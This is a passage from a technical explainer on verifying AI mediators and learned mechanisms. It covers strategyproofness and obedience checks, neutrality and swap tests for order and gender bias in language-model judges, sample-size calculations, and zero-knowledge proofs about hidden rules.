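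They tested the method on 65 distributions of values. Forty were random, and twelve were designed to make the method fail. Seven came from magic squares. Because the rows and columns of a magic square have equal totals, each bidder's values look uniform on their own, and the only structure is in the correlation between bidders. Three used real bids from eBay, the Ethereum blockchain and an American electricity market, and three were defined by simple continuous formulas.

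Exact strategyproofness cost the seller very little in these tests. In the main two-bidder comparison, the auctions earned on average 0.26 percent less than an upper bound that is generally out of reach. The best alternative, a version of RegretNet that Guo and colleagues had made fully strategyproof with their own techniques, fell short by 2.7 percent. With five bidders, the new method fell short by 0.87 percent and an ordinary second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price by 2.4 percent.

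Guo and colleagues also suggest auditing other mechanisms this way, by training a small network to imitate a mechanism and then verifying the network. But in their own results, the small networks were often monotone when the allocations they imitated were not, so a successful check of the network doesn't establish that the original mechanism is strategyproof. For the check to apply, the operator would have to use the network as the mediator's rule and commit to its weights.

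### What this implies for large models

The strategyproof versions of RegretNet used somewhat larger networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units. For five bidders, verifying them took 21 to 100 minutes. Such a network has about 3,200 weights. A language model with a billion weights is roughly 300,000 times as large, and verification time can grow much faster than network size because each additional ReLU can double the number of cases to check.

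Language models are hard to check for reasons besides their size. They use smooth functions that these integer programs cannot represent exactly. Their inputs are text, which has no obvious counterpart to "a higher bid". The monotonicity test applies to a narrow class of auctions and does not carry over to a mediator that recommends one of several actions. An operator who claims to have proved that a large language model is strategyproof should therefore explain which method she used and which inputs it covers.

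Dividing the mediator in two can avoid the problem. A large model turns each participant's letter into a few numbers, such as what each outcome is worth to her, and a small verified rule produces the recommendations from those numbers. The verification covers only the small rule, so a participant can still gain by writing angrily if the large model treats anger as a sign of a stronger case. To prevent this, the operator can show each participant her own numbers in private and let her correct them before the small rule runs. Because she can enter any numbers she likes, she gains nothing by influencing the model that suggests them.

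### Rules that are strategyproof by construction

An operator can also choose a design in which bidders cannot gain by lying, whatever the network has learned. An affine maximiser auction gives each bidder a weight and each possible allocation a bonus. It picks the allocation with the highest total of weighted bids plus bonus, and charges each bidder for how her presence affects the others. Training can adjust the weights and bonuses freely, and the auction stays strategyproof. But this family leaves out some good auctions.

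Menus are more flexible. In a menu-based auction, each bidder faces a list of options with prices. This menu may depend on the other bids but not on her own. The auction then gives her the option that is best according to her bid. Lying cannot change her menu, so it cannot get her a better option. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) cites a 1979 result by Hammond that every strategyproof auction can take this form.

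A second-price auction of one item is a simple case. Each bidder can either buy the item at the other's bid or get nothing and pay nothing, and only the higher bidder will want to buy. But suppose a network has learned to charge each of two bidders 80 percent of the other's bid. With bids of 10 and 9, bidder 1 faces a price of 7.20 and bidder 2 a price of 8, so both want to buy the only item.

Giving it to the higher bidder would spoil the incentives. A bidder with a value of 9 could bid 11, win against the bid of 10 and pay 8, for a gain of 1. One can instead raise bidder 1's price to 125 percent of bidder 2's bid. Bidder 1 then buys only if her bid is more than 1.25 times her rival's, and bidder 2 buys only if it is less. The two never clash, and neither can gain by lying. (The repaired auction does make bidder 1 outbid her rival by 25 percent in order to win, so being strategyproof does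 not make it neutral.)

GemNet automates this kind of repair for larger auctions. Its training penalises clashes, which makes them rare. Integer programs then find the smallest price changes that remove the remaining clashes on a grid of possible bids. To rule out clashes between the grid points, Wang and colleagues limit how quickly the network's outputs can change as the bids change, then add a safety margin to the prices.

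For two bidders and two items, the straightforward version required solving 10,000 integer programs, averaging 2.7 hours each. Several shortcuts reduced this to 3,527 programs of about a second each. GemNet has handled up to eight bidders and ten items. It earned more than affine maximiser auctions in every setting tested, and slightly less than RegretNet, which is not exactly strategyproof.

Menus are especially useful when the weights are secret. Suppose the public program f computes each participant's menu from the others' reports alone, then chooses the best option for her according to her own report. Anyone who reads f can see that no participant can gain by lying, whatever the weights are, as long as f uses the right payoffs and the options it chooses for different participants never clash. An execution proof for f therefore supports a claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that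 the choices never clash, because that depends on the weights.

Avoiding clashes is harder for a mediator that recommends actions than for an auction. In the Yield/Go game, an option for side 1 must specify how often side 2 will be told to yield, so the options chosen for the two sides must describe the same distribution.

### Limiting the average gain by sampling

Many successful mechanisms are not incentive compatible. Balcan and colleagues mention that the US Treasury has sold bills since 1929 through auctions in which winners pay their own bids. An operator may therefore reasonably make a weaker claim, such as that participants gain little on average from lying. She can support this claim statistically if she has a sample of realistic reports.

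Balcan and colleagues consider a participant who knows her own type but not the others', and who expects the others to report honestly. For each true type and each lie, they average her gain over N sampled lists of the others' types, and then take the largest average. If participants' types are independent and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the true figure exceeds this estimate by at most

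2√((2d/N) · ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/(2N)) · ln(2n/δ))

Here n is the number of participants, e is the base of natural logarithms and d measures how complicated the payoffs are as functions of the others' types. With two participants, d = 10 and 95 percent confidence, 100,000 samples give a margin of about 0.10 and 10 million give about 0.012.

Short lists of types need fewer samples. If two sides have 20 types each, there are 760 combinations of side, true type and lie. The standard bound used for obedience then gives a margin of 0.01 with about 193,000 samples for each side, provided no lie can gain or lose more than 1. With continuous types, the tester also needs a finite set of lies that represents the rest. Balcan and colleagues show that a plain grid works if the points at which payoffs jump are spread out, but can fail if they cluster, as in the first-price auction above.

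Sampling cannot establish strategyproofness, as Balcan and colleagues acknowledge. Strategyproofness must hold whatever the others report, and a profitable lie may exist only against reports that almost never appear in the sample.

Operators can also average in different ways. Curry and colleagues find the best lie for each list of valuations, as if the bidder knew the others' bids, then average the gains. Balcan and colleagues find the best lie for a participant who doesn't know the others' types, and report the largest gain for any type. An operator who quotes an "average gain from lying" should state which she means, because the average over all types can be low even when a few types gain a lot.

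### Rules simple enough to verify

In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) ask why a participant should believe that a mechanism is truthful. She could check the mechanism's code, but for arbitrary code this is extremely hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always settle it. They therefore restrict the form of the rule so that checking is easy.

Their example is a facility, such as a library, to be built along a road. Each resident reports where she lives and wants the library as close as possible. Suppose three residents live at kilometres 0, 4 and 8. A rule that takes the average puts the library at 4, but the resident at 8 can move it to 8 by claiming to live at 20. A rule that takes the median also puts it at 4, and she can't move it by claiming to live anywhere above 4. If she claims to live below 4, the library moves away from her.

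Brânzei and Procaccia write such rules as decision trees. Each branch point compares two reported locations, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives the library's location as a weighted average of the reports. To look for a lie that helps a resident, the checker takes one resident and two leaves. It tests whether she could move the outcome from the first leaf to the second by changing only her own report, and whether that would bring the library closer to her. It does this with linear programs, which computers solve quickly. The median rule for three residents has six leaves, and the full check takes 432 small linear programs. The work grows only polynomially with the number of residents and the size of the tree, and the answer is exact for every possible location.

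The restriction can make the outcome worse. The median minimises the total distance to the library, but a tree that computes it exactly becomes too large when there are many residents. If the tree's size may grow only polynomially with the number of residents n, the best truthful tree without randomness can produce a total distance that exceeds the minimum by a factor of order n/log n. Randomised trees can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

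They also mention earlier work by Kang and Parkes, in which an intermediary watches a mechanism's inputs and outputs without seeing its code. The intermediary is guaranteed to find any violation only after every possible input has occurred. A mediator's record of past sessions has the same limitation, however long it is.

### Lying and then disobeying

The auctions above impose their outcomes, so bidders can only manipulate them through their bids. A mediator only gives advice, so a participant can lie and then also disobey the advice. A rule can withstand lying and disobedience separately but fail when someone combines them.

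Suppose a mediator knows whether the state is L or R, which are equally likely, but the participant doesn't. She is either type A or type B, and she can choose L, choose R or play safe. If she reports A, the mediator tells her to play safe. If she reports B, it tells her to choose the action that matches the state. For example, the state could be the road a police patrol is on. Type A is a smuggler who wants to avoid the patrol, while type B has broken down and wants to meet it.

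Type A earns 3 from playing safe, 5 from choosing the action that does not match the state and 0 from choosing the one that does. She has four strategies:

| | Obeys the advice | Disobeys the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports A** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Reports B** | 0 | 5 |

If she is honest and obedient, she gets 3. If she reports B and follows the advice, she matches the state and gets 0. If she reports A and ignores the advice to play safe, she has to guess, and she averages 2.5. But if she reports B, the advice reveals the state, and she gets 5 by doing the opposite of what it recommends.

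Both separate tests miss this. The misreporting formula assumes she will follow the advice, so it compares 3 with 0. The obedience test assumes she reported honestly, so it compares 3 with 2.5. An operator could truthfully present a certificate for each property, and a type A participant would still gain 2 by misreporting and then disobeying the advice.

A communication equilibrium rules this out. Written as a formula, it requires that for every participant i, every true type t_i, every report t_i′ and every plan δ,

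E[u_i(t_i, δ(a), b) | i reports t_i′] − E[u_i(t_i, a, b) | i reports t_i] ≤ ε

Here a is the action that the mediator recommends to i, and b is what it recommends to the others, who report honestly and obey. The plan δ assigns an action to each recommendation she might receive. In the example, she plays R when told L, and L when told R. E is the average over everything she doesn't know, including the others' types, the seed and the state, which may also affect her payoff. If she reports honestly, so that t_i′ = t_i, the formula reduces to the obedience condition. If she plans to follow all advice, so that δ(a) = a, it reduces to the condition for honest reporting, averaged over the others' types.

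The tester can find the best plan without listing them all, because the best plan picks the best action after each recommendation. With eight actions, there are 8^8, or about 17 million, plans for each combination of true type and report. For each combination, the tester only has to find the best of the eight actions after each of the eight possible recommendations and add up the results, which takes 64 comparisons. When there are few types, the complete test is therefore hardly more work than the two separate ones.

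A mediator that fails the test may have to give less precise advice. Suppose type B earns 10 from matching the state, 3 from playing safe and 0 from the remaining action. If the mediator recommends the matching action to her only 60 percent of the time and the action that earns 0 otherwise, a type A who claims to be type B and does the opposite of the advice averages 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is no more than she gets by reporting honestly and following the advice. Type B still does best to be honest and obedient, but her average payoff falls from 10 to 6.

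## Checking neutrality between participants

Rule C always tells side 1 to go and side 2 to yield. It is obedient, and it cannot reward lying because the sides have nothing to report. But it still favours side 1, so neutrality requires a separate test.

### What "neutral" can mean

An operator who calls her mediator neutral may mean any of three things:

- The mediator is indifferent to labels, which is the formal definition of neutrality: participants who swap places only swap treatment.
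- The participants have equal expected gains.
- Neither the mediator nor its operator has a stake in the outcome.

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a landlord and a tenant play the Yield/Go game, and each reports whether it has a lawyer. If only one side has a lawyer, the mediator tells that side to go and the other to yield. Otherwise the mediator uses rule A, which gives each side 5 on average. This "lawyer rule" is indifferent to labels, because a tenant with a lawyer gets what a landlord with a lawyer would get. But if landlords have lawyers in 90 percent of disputes and tenants, independently, in 10 percent, landlords average about 6.6 and tenants about 2.6.

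Another mediator tells the landlord to go on odd-numbered dates and the tenant to go on even-numbered ones. Each side averages 4.5, but on any date the winner depends only on the label. A third mediator uses rule A, but the landlord owns the company that runs it.

| | Indifferent to labels | Equal expected gains | No stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer rule, independent operator | Yes | No | Yes |
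| Alternating dates, independent operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule A, landlord owns the operator | Yes | Yes | No |

A tester who has only the rule can check whether its treatment of participants depends on their labels. To compare their expected gains, she also needs the payoffs and the frequency of each list of reports. No test of the rule can reveal whether the operator has a stake, because that depends on contracts and ownership.

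Equal gains are hard to measure even with good data. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), Hale and Gratch staged 164 disputes between a buyer and a seller over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Each side divided 100 points among the issues. If the buyer gets a full refund and both withdraw their reviews without apologising, the buyer scores 73 and a seller with average preferences scores about 30. With a partial refund instead, the scores are 44.5 and about 50. The second deal's scores are closer, but its gains are more equal only if a point is worth as much to the buyer as to the seller.

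In 55 of the disputes, a GPT-5 mediator had instructions to be "neutral", but the experiment didn't test whether it was. An AI always played the buyer and a human always played the seller, so a difference in their scores could have come from the players rather than the mediator.

The human mediators in the same experiment earned a bonus only if the two sides reached a deal, so they had a reason to press for agreement but none to prefer the buyer or the seller. An operator who earns a fee for every compromise has a similar incentive. In the Yield/Go game, she would prefer rule B to rule A because B recommends (Yield, Yield) more often, even though B is not obedient.

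Knowing that a model has a stake in the outcome isn't enough to predict whom it will favour. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that could receive some of the resources they were dividing. Some favoured themselves, while others gave up their own share to benefit someone else.

### The relabelling test

To test whether a rule is indifferent to labels, a tester can follow these steps:

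1. Run the rule on a list of reports and record the probability of each combination of recommendations.
2. Permute the participants, so that each one's report now arrives under another's label.
3. Run the rule again.
4. Undo the permutation in the output, and compare the result with the first distribution.

The rule is neutral between participants if M(t) = σ⁻¹M(σt) for every list of reports t and every permutation σ, where M(t) is the distribution the rule produces. If the rule also takes the payoffs as input, the tester has to permute them too.

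Suppose a rule gives (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield) probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and after the swap it gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Undoing the swap exchanges the last two probabilities, which are equal, so the second distribution stays the same. It differs from the first by 0.05 on each of the last two outcomes. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.05, which is the most the label can change the probability of any event. The operator can set her tolerance for neutrality as a limit on this number.

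The tester must compare distributions, because single draws can differ even when a rule is neutral. Rule A is neutral, and with a seed of 0.9 it returns (Go, Yield). It takes no reports, so it returns the same pair after the tester swaps the participants, and undoing the swap gives (Yield, Go).

The tester can check ten participants with nine swaps between neighbours instead of all 3,628,800 permutations. Any permutation is a series of these swaps, so a rule that passes all nine exactly, for every list of reports, passes every permutation. If the rule passes them only approximately, the small errors can add up. Reversing the order of ten participants takes 45 swaps, so the total error could be 45 times the error of one.

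### Rules that pass by construction

An operator can make any two-sided rule neutral by running it in both orders and averaging:

p̄(a, b | t₁, t₂) = ½ [p(a, b | t₁, t₂) + p(b, a | t₂, t₁)]

Applying this averaging to rule C gives a fair coin toss between (Go, Yield) and (Yield, Go). If the averaging is part of the public program f, anyone who reads f can see that the mediator does not favor a participant because of their label, whatever the secret weights are. An execution proof for f then supports a claim about neutrality.

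Averaging over all orders is too slow for ten participants, so designers of larger systems build the symmetry into the network. An equivariant network applies the same weights to every participant's report and combines the results with operations such as sums, which don't depend on order. Reordering the inputs therefore reorders the outputs in the same way. The Neural Equilibrium Solver is an equivariant network.

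In *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (2023), Duan, Ma and Deng work out what such a design gains and loses. They study networks that predict equilibria from payoffs, and they relabel each player's actions instead of the players. They prove two benefits:

- Symmetry narrows the range of functions that the network can represent. The number of training games that guarantees good results on new games is therefore no larger than for an unrestricted network, and usually smaller.
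- If relabelled versions of a game are equally likely to occur, averaging a network that predicts correlated equilibria never increases the expected gain from disobeying. The reason is that an average of two distributions offers no more to a deviator than the average of what each offers.

The drawback is that an equivariant network cannot reach some equilibria. Suppose two players each choose one of two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. The places are interchangeable, so the network must give "both at the first" and "both at the second" the same probability, and therefore cannot send both players to the first with certainty.

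A neutral mediator loses no payoff in the meeting game, because it can toss one coin for both players and they always meet. Duan and colleagues prove that equivariance never lowers the highest total payoff that networks for correlated equilibria can achieve. It can lower it for networks that predict Nash equilibria, where the players randomise separately. In the meeting game, the players would miss each other half the time. In another example, with three actions each, the best equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, while the only one that a fully symmetric network can find has a total payoff close to 0.

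### Why identical participants need a random draw

If both sides send the same report t, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so a neutral rule must satisfy p(a, b | t, t) = p(b, a | t, t). A deterministic rule gives one pair of recommendations a probability of 1. If that pair were (Go, Yield), then (Yield, Go) would also need a probability of 1, which is impossible. A deterministic neutral rule must therefore give both sides the same advice when their reports match. Duan and colleagues use this argument for interchangeable actions, and it also applies to interchangeable participants.

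If the mediator in the Yield/Go game tells both sides to yield, each gains by going, and if it tells both to go, each gains by yielding. A neutral deterministic rule must give identical sides the same advice, so it cannot be obedient. Rule A is both neutral and obedient because it randomises.

A program that separates identical participants without a random draw must be using some other difference between them, such as alphabetical order or time of arrival. Yang and Zhang found that language models barely randomise when asked to, so the order of the two letters in the prompt may decide the outcome instead.

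### Order effects

An equivariant network can process two reports symmetrically, but a language model reads text in sequence, so one side's letter must come first. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this order affects legal decisions. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four language models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 configurations of language models, including three of those four, decided who should win. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in a subset of trials.

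The reversal changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of these trials, depending on the judge. Seven configurations also favoured one position at the 5 percent level. (The article's text counts eight, but its figures for Gemini do not support the eighth.)

| Judge | Reversal changed the winner | First party won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 40.9% |
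| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% |

The last row shows why a tester needs both columns. GPT-5 nano's two verdicts on the same case agreed less than half the time, which is below the rate expected by chance. But it chose the first party about as often as the second, so a count of wins alone would make it look as neutral as Gemini.

Consistent answers don't rule out an order effect. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared videos edited by humans and by AI. It gave the same answer in 83 to 87 percent of repeated runs, but its choices changed sharply when the videos swapped places.

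Models differ in the direction and strength of the order effect. *BayesJudge* (2026) analysed judgments of paired summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent answers on 142 pairs, choosing the second position on 68 and the first on 38. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used eight judges to compare chatbot answers containing advertisements, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable overall order preference in either test condition.

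Most of this evidence concerns models that pick winners. There is less evidence on mediators, and *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark built for them, does not score procedural fairness.

### Identity effects

Text also reveals who wrote it or whom it concerns. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested whether gender affects models' verdicts on 11,270 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other person's genders, and asked four models for verdicts.

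Swapping one person's gender changed 5.2 to 19.1 percent of verdicts. Some of these changes were noise, since the models didn't always repeat their verdicts, but noise should favour men and women equally, and 64 to 73 percent of the changes favoured women. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models found no fault with the narrator when his partner was a man, but three blamed him when his partner was a woman.

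The gender of the narrator, who was the person being judged, mattered less than the gender of the other person. Making the narrator a woman cut the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. An audit that varied only the narrator's gender would have missed most of the bias.

A mediator with this bias can still pass the relabelling test. If two sides swap letters, the details that reveal gender stay in the letters, so the advantage moves with them. The tester therefore has to change only those details in each letter. The operator must say beforehand which details should make no difference.

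Language and style belong on that list. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judge parallel texts inconsistently across languages and do worst in languages with little training data. It also cites earlier findings that models favour answers that are longer or refer to authorities. Role names may matter too. In *DRAssist* (2025), all three models tested on disputes over internet domain names leaned towards the complainant, though the cause is unclear.

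To avoid counting ordinary inconsistency as bias, a tester also needs to know how much the answers would vary anyway. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped the aggressor and the victim in 5,600 pairs of prompts about violations of international law. A second model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Rewording the opening sentence alone produced sizeable differences. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension added 1.24 points to these, compared with 0.57 for fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts.

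### Removing labels and mixing the order

Deleting identity labels works well when they are separate from the content. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li studied models debating questions with each answer marked as the model's own or a peer's. When the two answers differed, Qwen-32B adopted its peer's more often than it kept its own, and the two rates differed by 0.608 on a general-knowledge test. Removing the marks reduced the gap to 0.024. Signs of the writer's group are harder to remove from a letter about a dispute, because a remark about a pregnancy or a turn of phrase can reveal it.

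The order of the letters is easier to deal with. The program can use the seed to choose which letter comes first and replace the names with "Party X" and "Party Y". Over many seeds, this amounts to averaging the two orders, so the rule becomes exactly neutral with respect to position and name. But if the model's verdict depends on the order in a third of disputes, the seed now decides those disputes at random. Participants may accept that for a close case, but they should know how often it happens.

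### How many trials a swap test needs

The simplest swap test takes a set of different disputes, tosses a coin to decide which side comes first in each, and counts how often the first side wins. A neutral mediator should average 50 percent. To detect a true rate of 55 percent at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the tester needs

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

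independent trials. The 5 percent level means that she wrongly accuses a neutral mediator one time in twenty, which gives the factor 1.96. Power of 80 percent means that she catches a 55 to 45 preference four times in five, which gives 0.84. The 0.05 at the end is the distance between 55 and 50 percent, so halving the preference roughly quadruples the number of trials.

| True preference | Trials needed |
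|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | about 50 |
| 60 to 40 | about 190 |
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |
| 52 to 48 | about 4,900 |
| 51 to 49 | about 19,600 |

Many published tests are much smaller. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which is significant at the 5 percent level. GPT-4.1-mini preferred it on 17 of 29. That result is not significant, but it doesn't show that the model is neutral, because a test with 29 questions would detect a true 55 to 45 preference less than one time in twenty.

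The trials must be independent. Running one dispute 780 times measures the order effect in that dispute and says little about others.

A tester needs fewer disputes if each one is run in both orders. Suppose the side that comes first wins 55 percent of the time overall, and the order decides one dispute in five. Whichever side comes first wins both runs in 15 percent of disputes, and whichever comes second wins both in 5 percent. McNemar's test, which Sharma and colleagues used for gender, looks only at the disputes where the verdict changed with the order. About 30 of these are usually enough to detect a ratio of 15 to 5, so the tester needs about 150 disputes and 300 runs.

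An operator who wants to show that her mediator is neutral should report a margin of error rather than report that she found no significant difference. If the first side wins exactly half of 780 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46.5 to 53.5 percent. That supports a claim that any preference is smaller than 55 to 45, but not that it is zero.

### When equal treatment seems unfair

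Some people will object that treating unequal parties equally is unfair. The lawyer rule does not depend on the parties' labels, but it mostly benefits landlords. Suttle and Lillis found something similar in their AI judges. They randomly assigned the models that wrote the arguments to the two sides, and the strongest model still beat the weakest in 63 to more than 90 percent of trials. A judge with no preference for either label would therefore tend to favour whoever could afford the better advocate.

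The objection is sound, but it concerns which property the operator should announce. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to agree on. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many participants held them, then gave minorities more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised its drafts. People who want everyone to count equally will prefer the proportional weighting, while those who worry about outvoted minorities may prefer the later one. People have to choose between these weightings, though a test can establish which one a mediator uses.

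An operator can also help the weaker side while keeping the rule indifferent to labels. She could reverse the lawyer rule, so that when only one side has a lawyer, the mediator tells the other side to go. This passes the relabelling test, because a landlord without a lawyer would get the same help as a tenant without one. But a side with a lawyer, facing an opponent without one, could now raise its average payoff from 2 to 5 by hiding its lawyer. The operator would have to verify who has a lawyer or give up the claim that nobody gains by misreporting.

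## Proving a property of a rule that stays hidden

A tester needs the operator's permission to run a mediator on swapped letters or invented reports, and needs the weights to run the exact calculations for small networks. An operator who wants to keep her rule secret may refuse both. She can instead offer a proof that the rule she committed to has a given property.

### One commitment, two proofs

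In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, the property proof comes before the reports, so a participant can withdraw without revealing anything if the proof is missing or invalid. Their two-price rule, which appeared earlier with other prices, shows why an execution proof alone is not enough.

The seller sets two secret prices, each for a 50% chance of getting the item. A buyer pays the first price for a 50% chance if half her reported value is at least that price. She also pays the second price for the remaining 50% chance if half her reported value is at least as high as both prices. The rule is incentive compatible exactly when the first price is no higher than the second.

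Suppose the prices are 6 and 2, and the buyer values the item at 10. If she tells the truth, she gets nothing, because half of 10 is less than 6. If she claims 12, half of her report is 6, which is enough to meet both prices, so she gets the item for 8 and gains 2. The table compares this rule with one that has the same prices in the opposite order.

| Buyer with a value of 10 | Prices 6, then 2 | Prices 2, then 6 |
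|---|---|---|
| Reports 10 | Gets nothing | Pays 2 for a half chance, expected gain 3 |
| Reports 12 | Pays 8 for the item, gain 2 | Pays 8 for the item, gain 2 |
| Best report | 12 | 10 |
| Valid execution proof | Yes | Yes |
| Valid property proof | No | Yes |

A buyer who reports 12 sees the same result under both rules, and in both cases the seller can prove that her committed prices add up to 8. If the buyer honestly reports 10 under the first rule, the seller can prove that half of 10 is below the first price. Only the property proof distinguishes the rule that rewards lying from the one that doesn't.

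### Proving the order of two secret prices

The seller commits to each price bit by bit, using the scheme described earlier. She publishes a power of g for a 0 and a power of h for a 1. If prices run from 0 to 15, each takes four bits, so 6 is 0110 and 2 is 0010. The first price is no higher than the second exactly when at least one of these statements is true at every position:

- The first price has a 0 there.
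- The second price has a 1 there.
- At some earlier position, the first price has a 0 and the second price has a 1.

Every position passes when the prices are 2 and 6. The seller proves this with a procedure that shows she knows the exponents behind at least one of several sets of published values, without revealing which set.

With prices of 6 and 2, the second position fails because the first price has a 1 there, the second price has a 0, and both have a 0 at the only earlier position. To forge the proof, the seller would have to express a published power of h as a power of g, or the reverse, which the scheme makes infeasible.

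The property proof reveals a little about the prices. A buyer who pays 8 for the item, and knows that the first price is no higher than the second, can work out that the first price is at most 4, but not whether the prices were 2 and 6 or 4 and 4. Canetti and colleagues consider a rule hidden if a participant with realistic computing power, given two incentive-compatible rules that produce the same outcome from the same reports, cannot guess which one the operator used appreciably better than by tossing a coin.

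According to Canetti and colleagues, these proofs need so little computation that a smartwatch could handle them. This is because the theorem about the two prices reduces the check for incentive compatibility to one comparison between two numbers. Checking the definition directly would require comparing every possible value with every false report, which means 240 comparisons for whole values from 0 to 15 and infinitely many for fractional ones.

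Canetti and colleagues also give a general construction for rules of any form. The operator writes her rule as a program and proves the property in a formal language such as Lean, so that software can check the proof. She keeps the program and the formal proof secret, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid formal proof about the committed program.

The construction also works for hidden actions. An employer could offer a worker a secret share of net revenue and prove only that the expected pay is enough to compensate for the effort. This proof resembles the obedience proof for the hidden correlated equilibrium described earlier.

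But the operator must have an ordinary proof before she can hide it. A few lines of algebra are enough for the two prices. An arbitrary trained network comes with no such proof, so researchers usually run a checking algorithm on it and then prove that the check succeeded.

### Proofs about hidden neural networks

PANDA, which Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) present in *Certified but Private*, takes this approach. It proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input cannot change the network's answer. The statement is

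f_m(x) ≤ f_k(x) for every x whose entries all lie within Δ of those of x₀

Here x₀ is the chosen input, k is the class the network assigns to it, m is another class, and f_k and f_m are the network's scores for those classes. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that keeps its risk model secret but wants to show that a typo in a patient's symptoms would not change the predicted risk.

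PANDA builds on CROWN, an algorithm that encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines. For example, if the number z going into a ReLU is between −1 and 3, the output lies between z and 0.75z + 0.75. With such lines for every step, arithmetic gives limits on the scores over the whole range of inputs. The limits are valid but loose. When z is 0, the ReLU returns 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. CROWN can therefore fail to confirm a true claim.

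Searching for good lines takes a lot of computation, so PANDA does it outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines are valid. For smooth S-shaped functions, it checks each line at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

An earlier system, FairProof, proves local robustness and local fairness. Local fairness means that characteristics such as race or gender do not affect the answer for inputs near a given one. FairProof handles only ReLU networks and goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, up to 256 for 8 ReLUs and about a million for 20. Zhong and colleagues compared the two systems after rebuilding a part of FairProof that its developers had not released.

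| Network | FairProof: prove / verify | PANDA: prove / verify |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 66 s / 0.02 s | 35 s / 1.2 s |
| One hidden layer of 20 neurons | No proof in five attempts | 23 s / 1 s |
| Three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons (2.9 million weights) | Not attempted | 226–334 s / 10–14 s |

On the middle network, four of FairProof's attempts ran for more than an hour and the fifth exhausted 512 gigabytes of memory. PANDA ran on a single processor core. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width makes it run about eight times as long. A language model with a billion weights is more than 300 times as large as the largest network in the table.

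PANDA also has limitations for a mediator with secret weights. The version that Zhong and colleagues timed is not zero-knowledge, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They expect a zero-knowledge version to be slower by only a small constant factor. They also have not shown that the guarantee still holds after rounding to whole numbers, although in their tests PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN did.

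CROWN certified 54 of 100 tests for a classifier of medical queries and 3 of 100 for one that detects text written by robots. When an operator cannot produce a property proof of this kind, her rule may lack the property, or the method may be too weak to confirm it.

FairZK and OATH address fairness between groups. Zhong and colleagues describe both as proving global fairness from aggregate statistics, with weaker bounds than a local proof gives. Demographic parity, a common measure of this kind, compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. It can hold even if the network treats two nearly identical people differently, as long as such differences cancel out across the groups.

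### Using a local proof for a mediator

PANDA's method also covers more general statements, in which weighted sums of the network's outputs stay below given limits. Obedience can take this form. Suppose a small network takes two reports as input and scores each of the three outcomes in the Yield/Go game. The program then makes each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, as classifiers commonly do.

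For the payoffs assumed in that game, obedience with a tolerance of zero requires (Yield, Yield) to be at most twice as likely as the outcome in which this side yields alone. This holds when the score of the first outcome exceeds that of the second by no more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

If each report is a number between 0 and 1, a grid of 100 squares with sides of 0.1 covers every pair of reports. PANDA took 23 seconds for the network with 20 hidden neurons. At that speed per square, the operator could prove obedience for all pairs in about 40 minutes, provided CROWN's limits were tight enough in every square. Zhong and colleagues did not test such claims. The approach becomes impractical when there are many reports. With ten participants, the grid would have 10^10 boxes, and the proof would take about 7,000 years at the same speed.

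Local proofs are much less useful for showing that participants do best by reporting honestly. If no change of up to 0.1 in a participant's report can alter the advice, she gains nothing from a lie of that size. A larger lie may still benefit her, and covering the space with boxes doesn't rule that out, because incentive compatibility compares reports that may fall in different boxes.

| What the proof covers | Example | Use for a mediator |
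|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | The two-price rule | Honest reporting |
| Inputs close to a chosen one | PANDA, FairProof | Obedience for the reports in one session |
| A fixed dataset | A proof of accuracy on listed cases | Reviewing past decisions |
| New cases from a given source | An audit on freshly drawn cases | The rate of order effects or other failures |

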